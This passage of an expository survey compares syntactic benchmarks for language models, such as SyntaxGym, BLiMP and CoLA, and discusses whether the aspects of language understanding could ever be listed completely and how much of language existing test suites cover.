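| Garden-path effects | 6 | "Found" is surprising after a misleading opening |
| Gross syntactic expectation | 4 | After "After the minister praised the building", a second clause should follow |
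| Center embedding | 2 | In "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated", the verbs come in the right order |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | In "I know what our uncle grabbed", nothing fills the object's usual place |

They give the total as 34, but the tests they list in each group add up to 33, which is also the number on the SyntaxGym website at launch. The syntactic generalization score, or SG score, for the whole collection is the plain average of the test accuracies:

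SG = (1/*T*) Σ (items passed in test *t* / items in test *t*)

where *T* is the number of tests. A large group therefore counts for more. A model that passed everything except the licensing tests, and failed those completely, would score 23/33, or 70%. One that failed only center embedding would score 31/33, or 94%. The counts mostly reflect which tests earlier researchers had published, so they are no guide to how important each group is to English. Five of the constructions also have two tests each, one with extra words inserted before the critical region. The score thus covers fewer than 33 separate phenomena, and the collection as a whole reaches about a third of those in one introductory syntax textbook.

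The score distinguishes between models. Hu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 1 million to 42 million words and also tested larger existing models. The best, GPT-2-XL, scored more than twice as high as the worst, an LSTM. The type of network mattered more than the amount of text, and one model trained on parse trees matched a plain model trained on about 100 times as many words. Most models did badly on licensing.

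### BLiMP's pairs

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) covers English grammar with sentence pairs generated from templates, as Marvin and Linzen did. It has 12 categories, divided into 67 narrower *paradigms* of 1,000 pairs each. A model's overall score is the share of all 67,000 pairs in which the model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

| | SyntaxGym at launch | BLiMP |
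|---|---|---|
| Tests | 33 in 6 groups | 67 in 12 categories |
| Size of a test | Typically 20–30 items | 1,000 pairs |
| Sentences | Designed by hand | Generated from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries |
| Comparison | Surprisal in chosen regions, usually across four conditions | Probability of two whole sentences |
| Chance level | About 25% overall | 50% |
| Human score | None | 88.6% for individuals |

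BLiMP's scores are more stable because it has more items. If the items were independent, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% would be about 1.6 points with 1,000 pairs and 10 points with 25 items. The real advantage is smaller, because sentences from one template share a structure and so are not really independent. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for often producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar.

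The two sentences in each BLiMP pair have the same length, counted in vocabulary entries, and differ in at most one entry. Twenty people judged five pairs from each paradigm, and the majority agreed with BLiMP's labels 96.4% of the time.

However, a comparison of whole sentences also includes the words after the error. If "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous", a model may prefer "The cats are numerous" without having expected "are" after "The cats". To see how much this matters, Warstadt and colleagues also scored part of BLiMP at the critical word only. The average scores were similar under both methods, but with whole sentences Transformer-XL, a network trained on Wikipedia, did much worse on some categories and GPT-2 did better on one.

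The stricter SyntaxGym rule matters more for question words. English allows "I know what our uncle grabbed" but not "I know what our uncle grabbed the food", where the object's place should be empty. It also rules out "I know that our uncle grabbed", where that place should be filled. BLiMP tests these two errors in separate paradigms, and Warstadt and colleagues found that models mostly detected the first and failed on the second. They concluded that it takes several paradigms together to show how well a model has grasped such a rule.

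A model must get both comparisons right to pass a SyntaxGym item. A model that always caught the first error and never the second would average 50% over two BLiMP paradigms but score 0% on the SyntaxGym test. That score wouldn't show which comparison the model had failed, but the website also stores the surprisals, so a researcher can check.

Several phenomena do not fit into a pair of equally long sentences. Ellipsis usually removes words, which changes the length, so BLiMP covers only special cases of it. BLiMP also leaves out two binding principles that depend on whom the writer meant. In "Carlos saw him", for example, "him" cannot mean Carlos, but the sentence is fine if it means someone else, and nothing in the text shows which was intended.

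*Islands* are phrases from which a question word cannot be moved, which is why "Which is John fixing bikes?" is unacceptable. BLiMP tests them with pairs, but Warstadt and colleagues say a full assessment needs four conditions, crossing the presence of an island with an attempt to move something out of it. SyntaxGym's format allows that design. It also allows tests of garden paths, which have no unacceptable member to put in a pair. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* sorted SyntaxGym's conditions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and listed the garden-path conditions as neither. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues could use only 1,018 pairs from SyntaxGym for whole-sentence scoring.

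SyntaxGym's tests rely on a model reading from left to right, so Hu and colleagues left out models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides. Careful sentences also take time to write. Gauthier and colleagues say that garden paths depend on fine details of word choice and world knowledge that templates do not capture well, which is one reason the tests are so small.

Two models can also have nearly the same SyntaxGym average but very different BLiMP scores. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, trained models with about 500 million parameters on news articles. An ordinary model scored 80.9 on SyntaxGym and 72.3 on BLiMP. A model of the same size, trained on text with the grammatical structure of each sentence written into it, scored 80.7 on SyntaxGym and 83.7 on BLiMP.

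### Every verb or the likely verbs

Agreement is a single phenomenon on either list, but it applies to thousands of verbs, and a test uses only some of them. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right every time on "is" and "are" in the simplest sentences, but only 60% of the time on "swims". Their second LSTM, trained partly on a syntactic task, got "himself" and "themselves" right 100% of the time in simple reflexive sentences, but "herself" only 49%.

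Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that a score on a few hand-picked verbs confuses two abilities. One is *systematicity*, the ability to apply the rule to any verb. The other is *likely behavior*, meaning that the verbs a model would actually produce in that context come out in the right form. Each has its own measure. Let *c* be the beginning of a sentence, and for each verb ℓ in a large set *L*, let ℓ₊ be the correct form and ℓ₋ the wrong one. Then

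EW = the share of verbs in *L* for which P(ℓ₊ | *c*) > P(ℓ₋ | *c*)

MW = Σ P(ℓ₊ | *c*) / Σ [P(ℓ₊ | *c*) + P(ℓ₋ | *c*)]

EW ("equally weighted") counts a rare verb as much as a common one. MW ("model-weighted") gives more weight to verbs to which the model assigns higher probability.

Their example uses the keys and the cabinet again, in an imagined English with only two verbs, "be" and "exist". Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. A test that uses only "be" gives the model a perfect score. EW is 0.5, because the model gets "exist" wrong, and MW is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, the chance that the model produces a correct verb.

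Newman and colleagues then applied both measures to sentence openings from Marvin and Linzen's set and from BLiMP. They started with 3,562 verbs and kept those whose two forms were both single units in a model's vocabulary, which left between 980 and 1,265 depending on the model. A few of the results:

| Model and sentences | Original verbs | EW | MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (cased), "The bankers knew the officer smiles" type | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
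| GPT-2-XL, "The farmer near the parents smiles" type | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2-XL, BLiMP agreement | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

So the usual tests made the models look more systematic than they were. Some of GPT-2-XL's errors may not be real, since it reads from left to right and could take "The officer experience" as the start of a noun phrase, not as a subject with the wrong verb form. That cannot explain BERT's drop, because BERT sees the whole sentence.

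A test that uses only a few verbs can also underestimate a model. For the blank in "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the original test offers forms of "like", "hate" and "love". BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", so it scored two out of three. But its most probable verbs for the blank were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", all in the correct form.

Which measure to use depends on the claim. MW suits claims about whether a model will write grammatical English, and leaving out improbable words makes its writing more grammatical. In sentences with object relative clauses, a verb drawn from BERT's full distribution was correct 91% of the time, and one drawn from the top 60% of the probability was correct 97% of the time. The claim that a model has learned the agreement rule needs something closer to EW. SyntaxGym's 20 to 30 items give only a rough idea of either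 measure, and BLiMP's larger vocabulary helps only in part. GPT-2 did well on agreement in BLiMP, but Warstadt and colleagues thought it hard to rule out that the model had learned about particular words instead of the rule. They suggested testing models on invented words, which no model could have learned individually.

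## Can the aspects of language understanding be listed?

SyntaxGym has three tests for agreement, but its developers could have had thousands by counting each verb separately. Researchers have faced such choices since the 1990s, when several teams tried to list systematically what a program must handle to process a language. Their lists differ in length and, more importantly, in what they include. The job may only be unfinished, but some people argue that nobody could finish it. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

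### Lists since 1996

GLUE's diagnostic set loosely follows FraCaS, a European project on the meaning of sentences. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996), in *Using the Framework*, regarded the ability to draw inferences as part of understanding, so they wrote short inference problems. In one, the premise is "No delegate finished the report on time", and the question is whether no delegate finished the report. The right answer is "don't know", because somebody may have finished it late. The problems fall under nine headings: quantifiers (words such as "every" and "few"), plurals, anaphora (mostly pronouns that refer back to something), ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can supply), adjectives, comparatives, time, verbs, and attitudes such as believing. Stanford NLP's *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, a later machine-readable edition, has 346 problems.

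The quantifier problems show how such a list grows. Cooper and colleagues took 16 expressions, from "an" and "every" to "neither" and "at most two", and wrote a problem for each on each of five logical properties, making 80 problems, almost a quarter of the set. One property is that a statement stays true when its predicate becomes less specific. "Some" has this property, since "Some delegates finished the survey on time" implies that some delegates finished the survey, but the problem about the late report shows that "no" lacks it. Cooper and colleagues admitted that their list left out the great majority of inference patterns, but they were "firmly convinced" that every system with a genuine grasp of meaning ought to share a substantial core competence.

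*TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, names exhaustivity as one of the key properties of a test suite, alongside systematic design, control over the sentences and the inclusion of ungrammatical ones. Their project, which ended in March 1996, produced about 5,000 test items each for English, French and German. They chose ten phenomena by judging how important and how frequent each one was: complementation (the objects and clauses that a verb requires), agreement, modification, diathesis (such as active and passive), tense and related categories, sentence types, word order, coordination, negation, and a remainder that included parentheses and expressions of time. In December 1995, the English part still had no items for word order.

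*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) reports that suites of this kind then went out of use for about two decades. When researchers revived them to study neural networks, most of the new suites were less ambitious. One for machine translation covers five properties, and another, on word forms, covers 14. But a third, also for translation and partly based on TSNLP, covers 120 phenomena.

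CoLA, the grammaticality task in GLUE, has had two lists of linguistic features. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected its 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications and labelled the development set (1,043 sentences for checking systems while they are being built) with 15 broad classes and 63 finer features. Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, reported 13 broad classes and 59 finer ones for the same sentences. No count is final because, according to the 2018 paper, linguistics has no agreed set of key phenomena, and any attempt to create one would probably be controversial and too simple.

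Chen and Gao (2022) compiled another list, *CURRICULUM*, partly in answer to Raji and colleagues, who had asked for benchmarks that map out particular skills. It covers 36 phenomena in eight categories, with one dataset for each phenomenon. Chen and Gao looked for English datasets that other researchers had already published and that required no specialist knowledge of fields such as medicine, so the list partly reflects what those researchers thought worth building. It includes negation and hypernymy (a poodle is a dog), but also puns, social common sense and the comprehension of long passages.

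| List | Broad headings | Finer divisions | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS | 9 | 47 | Inferences from English sentences |
| TSNLP | 10 | Vary by type of phrase | English, French and German grammar |
| CoLA labels, 2018 | 15 | 63 | English example sentences from linguists |
| CoLA labels, 2019 | 13 | 59 | The same sentences |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 4 | 33 | Inferences from English sentences |
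| CLUE | 9 | None | Inferences from Chinese sentences |
| Curriculum | 8 | 36 | Inference, common sense and reading in English |

AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) compared the diagnostic sets of several such suites and found no common names for the categories and no standard set of phenomena. They asked why the field has nothing like an industrial ISO standard, and proposed that linguists supervise building one global hierarchy.

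Part of the disagreement is only about which heading a phenomenon belongs under. Ellipsis is a main heading in FraCaS, while GLUE puts it under predicate-argument structure. A 2010 list for entailment problems puts apposition, as in "Paris, the capital of France", under syntax, discourse and reasoning at once. Moving the ellipsis problems to another heading would not change a model's answers to them, so a common hierarchy could settle such differences without much loss.

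It would be harder to agree on what belongs in the hierarchy. FraCaS tries to exclude inferences that depend on background knowledge, whereas GLUE makes knowledge one of its four groups, and Curriculum adds several kinds of reasoning that a linguist might not call linguistic. A committee could vote on where to draw the boundary, but the vote wouldn't show that the list was complete.

### Unlimited sentences

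A common argument against any complete list is that a language has infinitely many sentences. The argument fails, because a finite set of rules can produce infinitely many sentences. Here is a grammar with four rules, where S stands for a sentence and N for a name:

1. S → N left
2. S → N said that S
3. N → Mary
4. N → John

The four rules produce "Mary left", "John said that Mary left", "Mary said that John said that Mary left" and so on without end. With *k* uses of the second rule, they produce 2^(*k*+1) different sentences, or 2,048 for *k* = 10. Yet this list of four rules completely describes the grammar of this tiny language.

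Generative linguists, who follow Noam Chomsky, hope to do something similar for real languages. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman recall that in 1957 Chomsky called a grammar adequate if it generates all the strings that native speakers judge acceptable and no others. If English has a finite grammar of this kind, its rules would be a complete list of the aspects of English syntax.

An unlimited number of sentences does cause a problem for testing. Suppose a system handles up to three uses of "said that" in a row but fails on four or more. If no test sentence uses it more than twice, the system will pass even though it has not learned the second rule. A tester can reduce this risk by choosing longer and more varied sentences, which requires more test items but not a longer list of aspects.

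Inference raises a deeper difficulty than syntax does. Cooper and colleagues point out that natural language can express everything that first-order logic can, and more. (First-order logic is the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", applied to individual things.) For instance, "Some critics admire only one another" has no equivalent in first-order logic. Logicians have a short, complete set of inference rules for first-order logic, although no procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows. Some stronger logics have no complete set of rules that a machine could check. If valid inference in English is as strong as in those logics, nobody could finish listing its patterns.

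This comes closer to ruling out a complete list, but only if understanding English requires recognising every valid inference. Competent speakers don't recognise them all, and a list of the ones they do recognise could still be finite.

### Finer divisions and combinations

A second line of argument starts from the phenomena themselves. Each of them divides into smaller ones. Reflexive pronouns, for example, split into "himself", "herself" and "themselves", and the LSTM that Marvin and Linzen trained on an additional syntactic task treated these very differently. Phenomena also combine. SyntaxGym started with 33 tests, and if each test is one phenomenon, the numbers of possible pairs and triples are

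33 × 32 / 2 = 528

33 × 32 × 31 / 6 = 5,456

With 25 items per test, covering all pairs would take 13,200 items and covering all triples 136,400. There are 2³³ − 1, or about 8.6 billion, combinations of any size.

Ordinary sentences normally combine several phenomena. In CoLA, the average sentence has 3.22 of Warstadt and Bowman's broad features and 4.31 of the finer ones. Tests that isolate each phenomenon therefore use a kind of sentence that is rare in practice. The TSNLP team deliberately kept sentences short, used simple statements and left out modifiers, so that a failure would point to a single cause. FraCaS has a few headings for combinations, including ellipsis with pronouns and ellipsis with quantifiers.

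Whether a combination of phenomena is a new aspect depends on whether it requires new knowledge. Someone who knows how relative clauses and agreement work can judge "The farmer that the clerks admire knows" without learning a third rule. A language model might handle both phenomena separately and still fail here, so a tester has good reason to test the combination. The list of things to test can therefore become extremely long even though there are few things to know. That list is still finite, so the numbers above rule out a complete set of tests in practice but not in principle.

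The finer divisions are not separate units either. Warstadt and Bowman calculated how strongly their features go together in the same sentences, using the Matthews correlation, which GLUE also uses to score CoLA. They checked all 1,953 pairs of the 63 finer features. Sixty pairs had a correlation of at least 0.2, and 15 had at least 0.5. They give three causes:

- Some definitions overlap. Expletives, such as "there" in "There are birds singing", are by definition a kind of added argument.
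- English grammar links some features. Main-clause questions need an auxiliary verb at the front, so questions and auxiliaries occur together.
- The choice of sources links others. Embedded questions and ellipsis go together largely because CoLA includes an article about sentences like "I saw someone, but I don't know who".

An experiment with parsing shows how much the length of a list can depend on the method of counting. The Penn Treebank is a collection of English text in which annotators have drawn each sentence's grammatical structure as a tree. A grammar can be read off the trees by writing a rule for each way a phrase divides into parts. Krotov, Hepple and colleagues, in *Compacting the Penn Treebank Grammar*, report that the number of rules grows roughly with the square root of the amount of text. Four times as much text gives about twice as many rules, with no sign that the list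 will end.

Krotov and colleagues suspected that the number of rules kept growing because the trees leave some structure unmarked. So they removed every rule whose pattern the other rules could already build. If one rule makes a noun phrase from "the" plus a noun, and another makes one from a noun phrase plus a prepositional phrase, the grammar doesn't need a third rule for "the" plus a noun plus a prepositional phrase. The number of rules in the reduced grammar approached a limit as the text grew. The same trees can therefore support an open list of rules or a closed one, depending on whether these redundant rules are counted.

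The shorter grammar parsed sentences rather badly. When Krotov and colleagues also took into account how probable each rule was, they could remove 58% of the rules without a significant change in performance. Some of the rules that were redundant in theory must have held useful information about which structures people use. One of the main disputes between theories of grammar is whether such information belongs on a list of aspects.

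### Hundreds of thousands of constructions

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, think that general headings such as agreement and negation misrepresent what speakers know. They propose that mastering a language means mastering a network of hundreds of thousands of *constructions*, which are learned associations between a form and a range of functions. Words, idioms and general patterns like the passive are all constructions. Many others lie in between, with some fixed words and some open slots.

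"X is the new Y" is one of these. People can use it to make new sentences, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", and they also know familiar examples like "50 is the new 40". But "Orange is the new oil" and "103 is the new 101" sound strange, because the pattern playfully suggests that X now has the place in the culture that Y used to have. Logic doesn't capture this meaning well, since it would presumably treat "Orange is the new black" and "Black is the old orange" as equivalent, and they aren't.

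Weissweiler and colleagues say that broad rules allow sentences most speakers would avoid, such as "Explain him the problem", and explain too little of what phrases mean. A general rule for colour words seems to work for "green cube", a thing that is both green and a cube, but not for "green tea", which is closer to yellow, "green card", which lets someone live in the United States, or "green light", which gives permission to go ahead. Speakers still mostly agree on what these phrases mean. The linguist Ray Jackendoff has estimated that people learn tens of thousands of familiar phrases.

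The number of constructions would make the list long but not impossible to write, since lexicographers already write dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of entries. Testing the constructions would take more work. With 25 items each, 200,000 constructions would need 5 million items, and Weissweiler and colleagues want test sentences from real texts, checked by people for naturalness and tried in varied contexts.

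Two other features of the theory are more damaging to the idea of a complete list. First, the network has no obvious unit to count, since a speaker stores both "50 is the new 40" and the general pattern that produced it. Second, the meaning of a construction depends on its context. People understand that red hair is rather orange, that a red book may be about communism and that crossing a red line may have consequences. A list could include these conventional cases, but speakers also interpret new ones using whatever they know about the situation, and nobody has a list of everything that might be relevant.

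Entailment tests have the same difficulty. Suppose someone says "The boy is depressed; the boy is not depressed." In a GLUE-style task, the second statement contradicts the first. Weissweiler and colleagues point out that a listener would look for a sensible interpretation, perhaps that the boy's doctors disagree, or that he is sad without being ill. They consider this part of understanding language, and a model that answers "contradiction" may have missed something.

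Generative linguists have a reasonable reply about the length of the list. They have always kept the lexicon, the store of words, separate from the grammar. Everybody agrees that the lexicon is long, but the grammar may need only a few operations, perhaps only one, called Merge, which joins two units into a larger one ("the" with "cat", then "saw" with "the cat"). Idioms and the fact that "explain" doesn't take two objects can go into the lexicon. On this view, agreement and the other entries in a suite like SyntaxGym are effects of a few principles combining with the properties of particular words, rather than basic parts of a speaker's knowledge.

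Patterns such as "He charmed his way into the meeting" make it difficult to separate grammar from lexicon. This pattern allows many verbs, as a rule would, but requires the noun "way", as an idiom would. A generative linguist could keep the two separate by storing the pattern as a special property of the word "way", but the grammar and lexicon together may then be about as long as in the constructionist account. CoLA already mixes the two kinds of knowledge, since one of its three largest sources is a reference work on thousands of individual verbs.

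The judgements that a generative grammar has to match are also less definite than Chomsky's definition requires. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people rated part of CoLA and gave graded judgements, not a clear yes or no. When Warstadt, Singh and Bowman asked five linguistics PhD students to judge 200 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with the published label on 13% of them. Errors in scanning the original texts explain one or two percentage points, and missing context or differences in dialect may explain much of the rest. The set of "all and only the acceptable sentences" therefore has no sharp boundary. But the majority agreed with the label on the other 87%, which leaves a large body of clear judgements for a finite grammar to explain.

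### Situations of use

*On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) starts from what people are doing when they use language, whereas all the lists above concern words, sentences or passages of text. It arranges uses of language on two scales, one for how much the people involved can interact and one for how much background and surroundings they share. Two friends cooking together are high on both. If one says "not that one, the other one", the listener can see what is on the table and ask again if necessary. A reader of an encyclopedia can't interrupt, so its writer has to make everything explicit.

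Schlangen follows the linguist Charles Fillmore in treating face-to-face conversation as the basic use of language. Children learn conversation first and learn to deal with technical writing much later, usually at school. Language technology has developed in the opposite order, starting with formal writing. In 2023, Schlangen found that all the large "general" evaluations tested language with little interaction and little shared context, and called this the *coverage problem*.

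Conversation also requires abilities that are never needed to understand an isolated sentence. Listeners keep track of what the other person knows and what both of them have already accepted. They interpret words as they arrive and ask for clarification before a misunderstanding goes too far. They watch gestures and remember new facts for later in the conversation. A list of sentence phenomena such as agreement and negation would omit these abilities, however detailed it was.

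A list may still be possible. Schlangen offers a short one, as a model of what someone needs to understand. It includes knowledge of the language, knowledge of the world, a representation of the situation under discussion, a record of what the conversation or text has mentioned, and a picture of the other person. The record of what has been mentioned matters for pronouns. Suppose a text describes a nearly bankrupt company that "did not own a car" and then adds, "It was on the verge of collapse." "It" must refer to the company, since there is no car. If the company did own a car, "it" could also refer to the car.

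No list of situations can be complete, because interaction and shared context vary by degrees and people keep inventing new ways to communicate. But a tester can sample a scale without testing every point on it. Schlangen's two scales could serve as a rough guide for choosing situations deliberately, and most suites have no such guide. The tester would still have to judge how common or important each kind of situation is.

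Schlangen also raises an objection that no sampling would answer. Testers treat a correct answer as a symptom of something inside the system, but in everyday life an answer is also a commitment. A customer who is refused a loan can ask the bank for its reasons and expect somebody to take responsibility for them. Schlangen doubts that this responsibility can ever be separated from human involvement. If understanding includes this responsibility, then it is partly a relation between people, which a set of questions with an answer key cannot test. But someone who uses "understanding" to mean a mental ability can reasonably reply that responsibility is a different matter.

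### Defining comprehension first

*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) offers the most constructive answer to these difficulties. Dunietz and colleagues propose to state first what a reader should understand from a certain kind of text, then derive the questions from that statement. They object to the usual method of looking for questions that are hard for current systems, which they compare to training as a sprinter by choosing whichever gym exercises look difficult. Question writers also tend to skip what seems obvious to people, even when a machine might not know it.

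They tried this for short stories. Psychologists had found that readers mainly follow four things, and the team turned these into a template of four groups of questions:

- Spatial: where are the people and things at each point, and where do events happen?
- Temporal: what happens, and in what order?
- Causal: how do events and states lead to later ones?
- Motivational: how do beliefs, desires and emotions lead people to act?

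Their example is a dog called Rover, who runs outside, barks when he feels the rain and runs back in. To explain why he ran in, an annotator has to compare what he did with an alternative, such as staying where he was. If he goes in, he will be inside, and things inside don't get rained on. Rover doesn't want to get rained on, since most dogs prefer to stay out of the rain. Each of these steps, even the obvious ones, can become a test question.

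In a small trial, they wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories and gave them to XLNet, a strong model at the time. XLNet answered 37% correctly, while two human readers averaged 96% and guessing would have given 15%. When XLNet and the readers had to get both versions of a reworded question right, XLNet scored 20% and the readers scored 93%. XLNet had scored about 82% on RACE, the exam-based reading test that the two stories came from.

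The trial tested a 2019 model on only two stories. The team wrote the wrong answers to be tempting, so trickier options could explain part of the fall from 82% to 37%. Even so, the trial makes it plausible that a model can score well on a collection of questions and still miss basic facts in a story.

A definition of this kind makes a complete list possible, because once somebody has accepted the template and chosen a story, there is a clear standard for which questions are missing. However, Dunietz and colleagues present the template only as a minimum. It does not cover a story's message or its resemblance to other stories, and it leaves out most questions that involve counting, although some of those can be answered from the information it does cover.

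Even within the template, the "why" questions have no natural end. In a pilot with 12 stories, annotators largely agreed on the causes they mentioned, but guidelines have to allow for people stopping at different depths. One person may stop at dogs disliking rain, and another may add that dogs dislike getting wet. Dunietz and colleagues suggest merging the answers and weighting each fact by how many annotators mentioned it. That produces a usable list for scoring, based on what annotators find worth saying.

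### What counts as an aspect depends on the theory

Each account gives a different list of aspects for the sentence "She explained him the problem." For a generative linguist, it may involve one general rule for verbs with two objects and one fact about the word "explain". For Weissweiler and colleagues, the oddness of the sentence belongs to what speakers know about the two-object construction, which tends to occur with plain verbs like "tell" rather than Latin-sounding ones like "proclaim". On the story template, the oddness isn't an aspect at all, since a reader who knows who explained what to whom has understood the sentence. Schlangen's account would add whether a listener who was unsure what she meant could ask.

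TSNLP tried to avoid depending on any one theory. It recorded which words depend on which instead of drawing full trees, so that linguists with different views of phrase structure could use the sentences. This made the suite more widely useful, but it wasn't neutral. Weissweiler and colleagues criticise a more recent scheme of the same general kind, Universal Dependencies, for assuming that all languages share one set of grammatical relations. The choice of ten mostly syntactic headings also leaves out conversation, whatever notation the annotators use.

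Schlangen concludes that anyone who measures general language understanding should state what they assume it consists of. It is then possible to answer whether a list of its parts can be complete, though the answer depends on the definition. If linguists could agree on a finite grammar, they could list all its syntactic rules. A list of constructions could in principle be complete for one group of speakers at one time, but it would be enormous, and its compilers would have to decide what counts as one entry. The strongest obstacles are outside grammar. People use open-ended knowledge to interpret what they hear, and the range of situations where they use language keeps changing.

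SyntaxGym has a better chance than GLUE of covering its subject completely, because a complete list is more conceivable for syntax than for any other part of language. GLUE has no definition of understanding that researchers could use to identify missing aspects, so if they added a tenth task, its coverage would widen but they still would not know how much was left.

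## How much of language existing suites cover

Nobody has a complete list of the phenomena of English syntax, but every textbook contains a partial one. Hu and colleagues used Andrew Carnie's *Syntax: A Generative Introduction* (2012) to check the breadth of SyntaxGym's initial tests. Each chapter of the book ends with a summary of the ideas and rules it introduced. From 15 of these summaries, they took the entries that refer to observable facts about sentences and don't presuppose a particular theory. This left 47 phenomena, ranging from number, person and case to passives, ellipsis and yes/no questions. Their tests touched on 16 of the 47 phenomena (about 34%), drawn from 11 of the 15 chapters (about 73%).

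The tests look broader by chapter than by phenomenon because a chapter counts as covered if they include just one of its phenomena. Tests that covered exactly one phenomenon in each of the 15 chapters would score 100% by chapter but only 32% (15 of 47) by phenomenon.

Hu and colleagues also counted generously, ticking a phenomenon if a model needed some part of it to pass any of their tests, even if the test wasn't written for that purpose. For instance, they ticked "parts of speech" because of their pseudo-cleft tests, which use sentences like "What the worker did was board the plane". English normally requires a verb phrase ("board the plane") after "did was" and a noun phrase ("the plane") after "repaired was". To pass, a model has to tell noun phrases from verb phrases, but it doesn't have to recognise adjectives, adverbs or prepositions.

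The rule for passing a pseudo-cleft item is also lenient, because the surprisals of the two mismatched phrases only have to add up to more than those of the two matched ones. Suppose a model gives "board the plane" a surprisal of 6 after "did was" and 12 after "repaired was", and gives "the plane" 7 after "did was" and 8 after "repaired was". The mismatched phrases total 12 + 7 = 19 and the matched ones 6 + 8 = 14, so the model passes. Yet it gives "the plane" a higher probability after "did", where it doesn't belong, than after "repaired". Hu and colleagues thought a stricter rule might be unfair, because people can make sense of "What the worker did was the plane" by taking "did" to mean "fixed". Even so, an entry as broad as "parts of speech" counts as covered because of a test that a model can pass while getting one of the two comparisons wrong.

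Hu and colleagues left out textbook entries that depend on a theory, such as the theta criterion, a principle about how verbs assign roles to their subjects and objects. They also skipped the book's last two chapters, which present alternative theories. Both choices are reasonable, since a test of what a model has learned about sentences shouldn't depend on one linguist's analysis of them. But the remaining entries are only what a beginner learns, and the tests cover about a third of them. Hu and colleagues described their own work and BLiMP as first steps.

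### Where the testing concentrates

Most research on what language models know about syntax does not use a benchmark suite. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers that directly tested the syntactic abilities of transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT, GPT-2 and most later language models. The review covers papers up to the end of July 2025. Only 42 of them used benchmark suites, of which 29 used BLiMP, 11 used CoLA and 3 used SyntaxGym.

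Graichen and colleagues sorted the work under ten labels for phenomena and an eleventh for benchmarks. Most studies concern what they call formal syntax, which includes parts of speech, agreement, word order and the division of sentences into phrases. Far fewer concern phenomena where grammar and meaning interact, such as negation, ellipsis and which noun a pronoun can refer to. They suggest one reason is that existing tools make formal syntax easy to study, especially in English. Individual papers are also narrow, with 62% covering a single label and another 24% covering two.

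The neglected phenomena also seem to be harder for models. Eleven of the papers reported BLiMP results by category. In these, the median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for binding, quantifiers, negative polarity items and several other categories that depend partly on meaning. Results from outside the benchmarks only partly agree. Graichen and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 accuracy scores from 76 studies in 113 languages, adjusting for the type of model, the study and the resources available for each language. Accuracy was about 11 percentage points above average on agreement and about 9 points below average on negation. Binding showed no clear difference, and 77% of the agreement results came from a single study. Still, a suite that gives the most space to popular topics will probably overstate how well models handle the rest of syntax.

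The concentration on English is even stronger. Of the 337 papers, 69% tested only English and 91% included it. Graichen and colleagues searched with English keywords, so they may have missed some papers on other languages, but probably too few to change this result much. Testing more languages adds phenomena to the list. For example, a Spanish version of SyntaxGym tests the subjunctive mood and flexible word order, along with phenomena that Spanish shares with English.

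Suites that cover many languages usually test each one lightly. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets and cover 219 languages. They describe the coverage as "wide but thin". The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests in a median of 14 of the audit's 15 kinds of task, while the 160 languages with few resources typically have tests in one to three. For the languages with the fewest resources, more than half of the testing is translation or classification, such as judging sentiment.

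In 56% of cases where a dataset covers a language, its content was translated from English. A translated test tends to miss whatever would not have belonged in the English original, such as Spanish word order. Uppadhyay and colleagues found the most culturally grounded material in datasets that native speakers had written from scratch, but those datasets covered few languages.

### How benchmark authors choose their items

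A suite with gaps can still be a fair sample if its authors have defined what they are sampling from and sampled it systematically. Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark authors do this. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. Then 29 reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

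The reviewers recorded four ways of choosing test items. Many benchmarks combine several of them, so the middle column adds up to more than 100%.

| Method | What the authors do | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Take items from data that is easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Criterion | Keep the items in a larger set that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Targeted | Define the range of possible items and pick from it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
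| Random | Define the range of possible items and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Only random sampling gives an estimate for the whole range with a known margin of error, and 7% of the 445 benchmarks (about 31) relied on it alone. Targeted sampling can spread the items more evenly over a range than a small random sample, but the result depends on the benchmark authors' judgement of where each item belongs.

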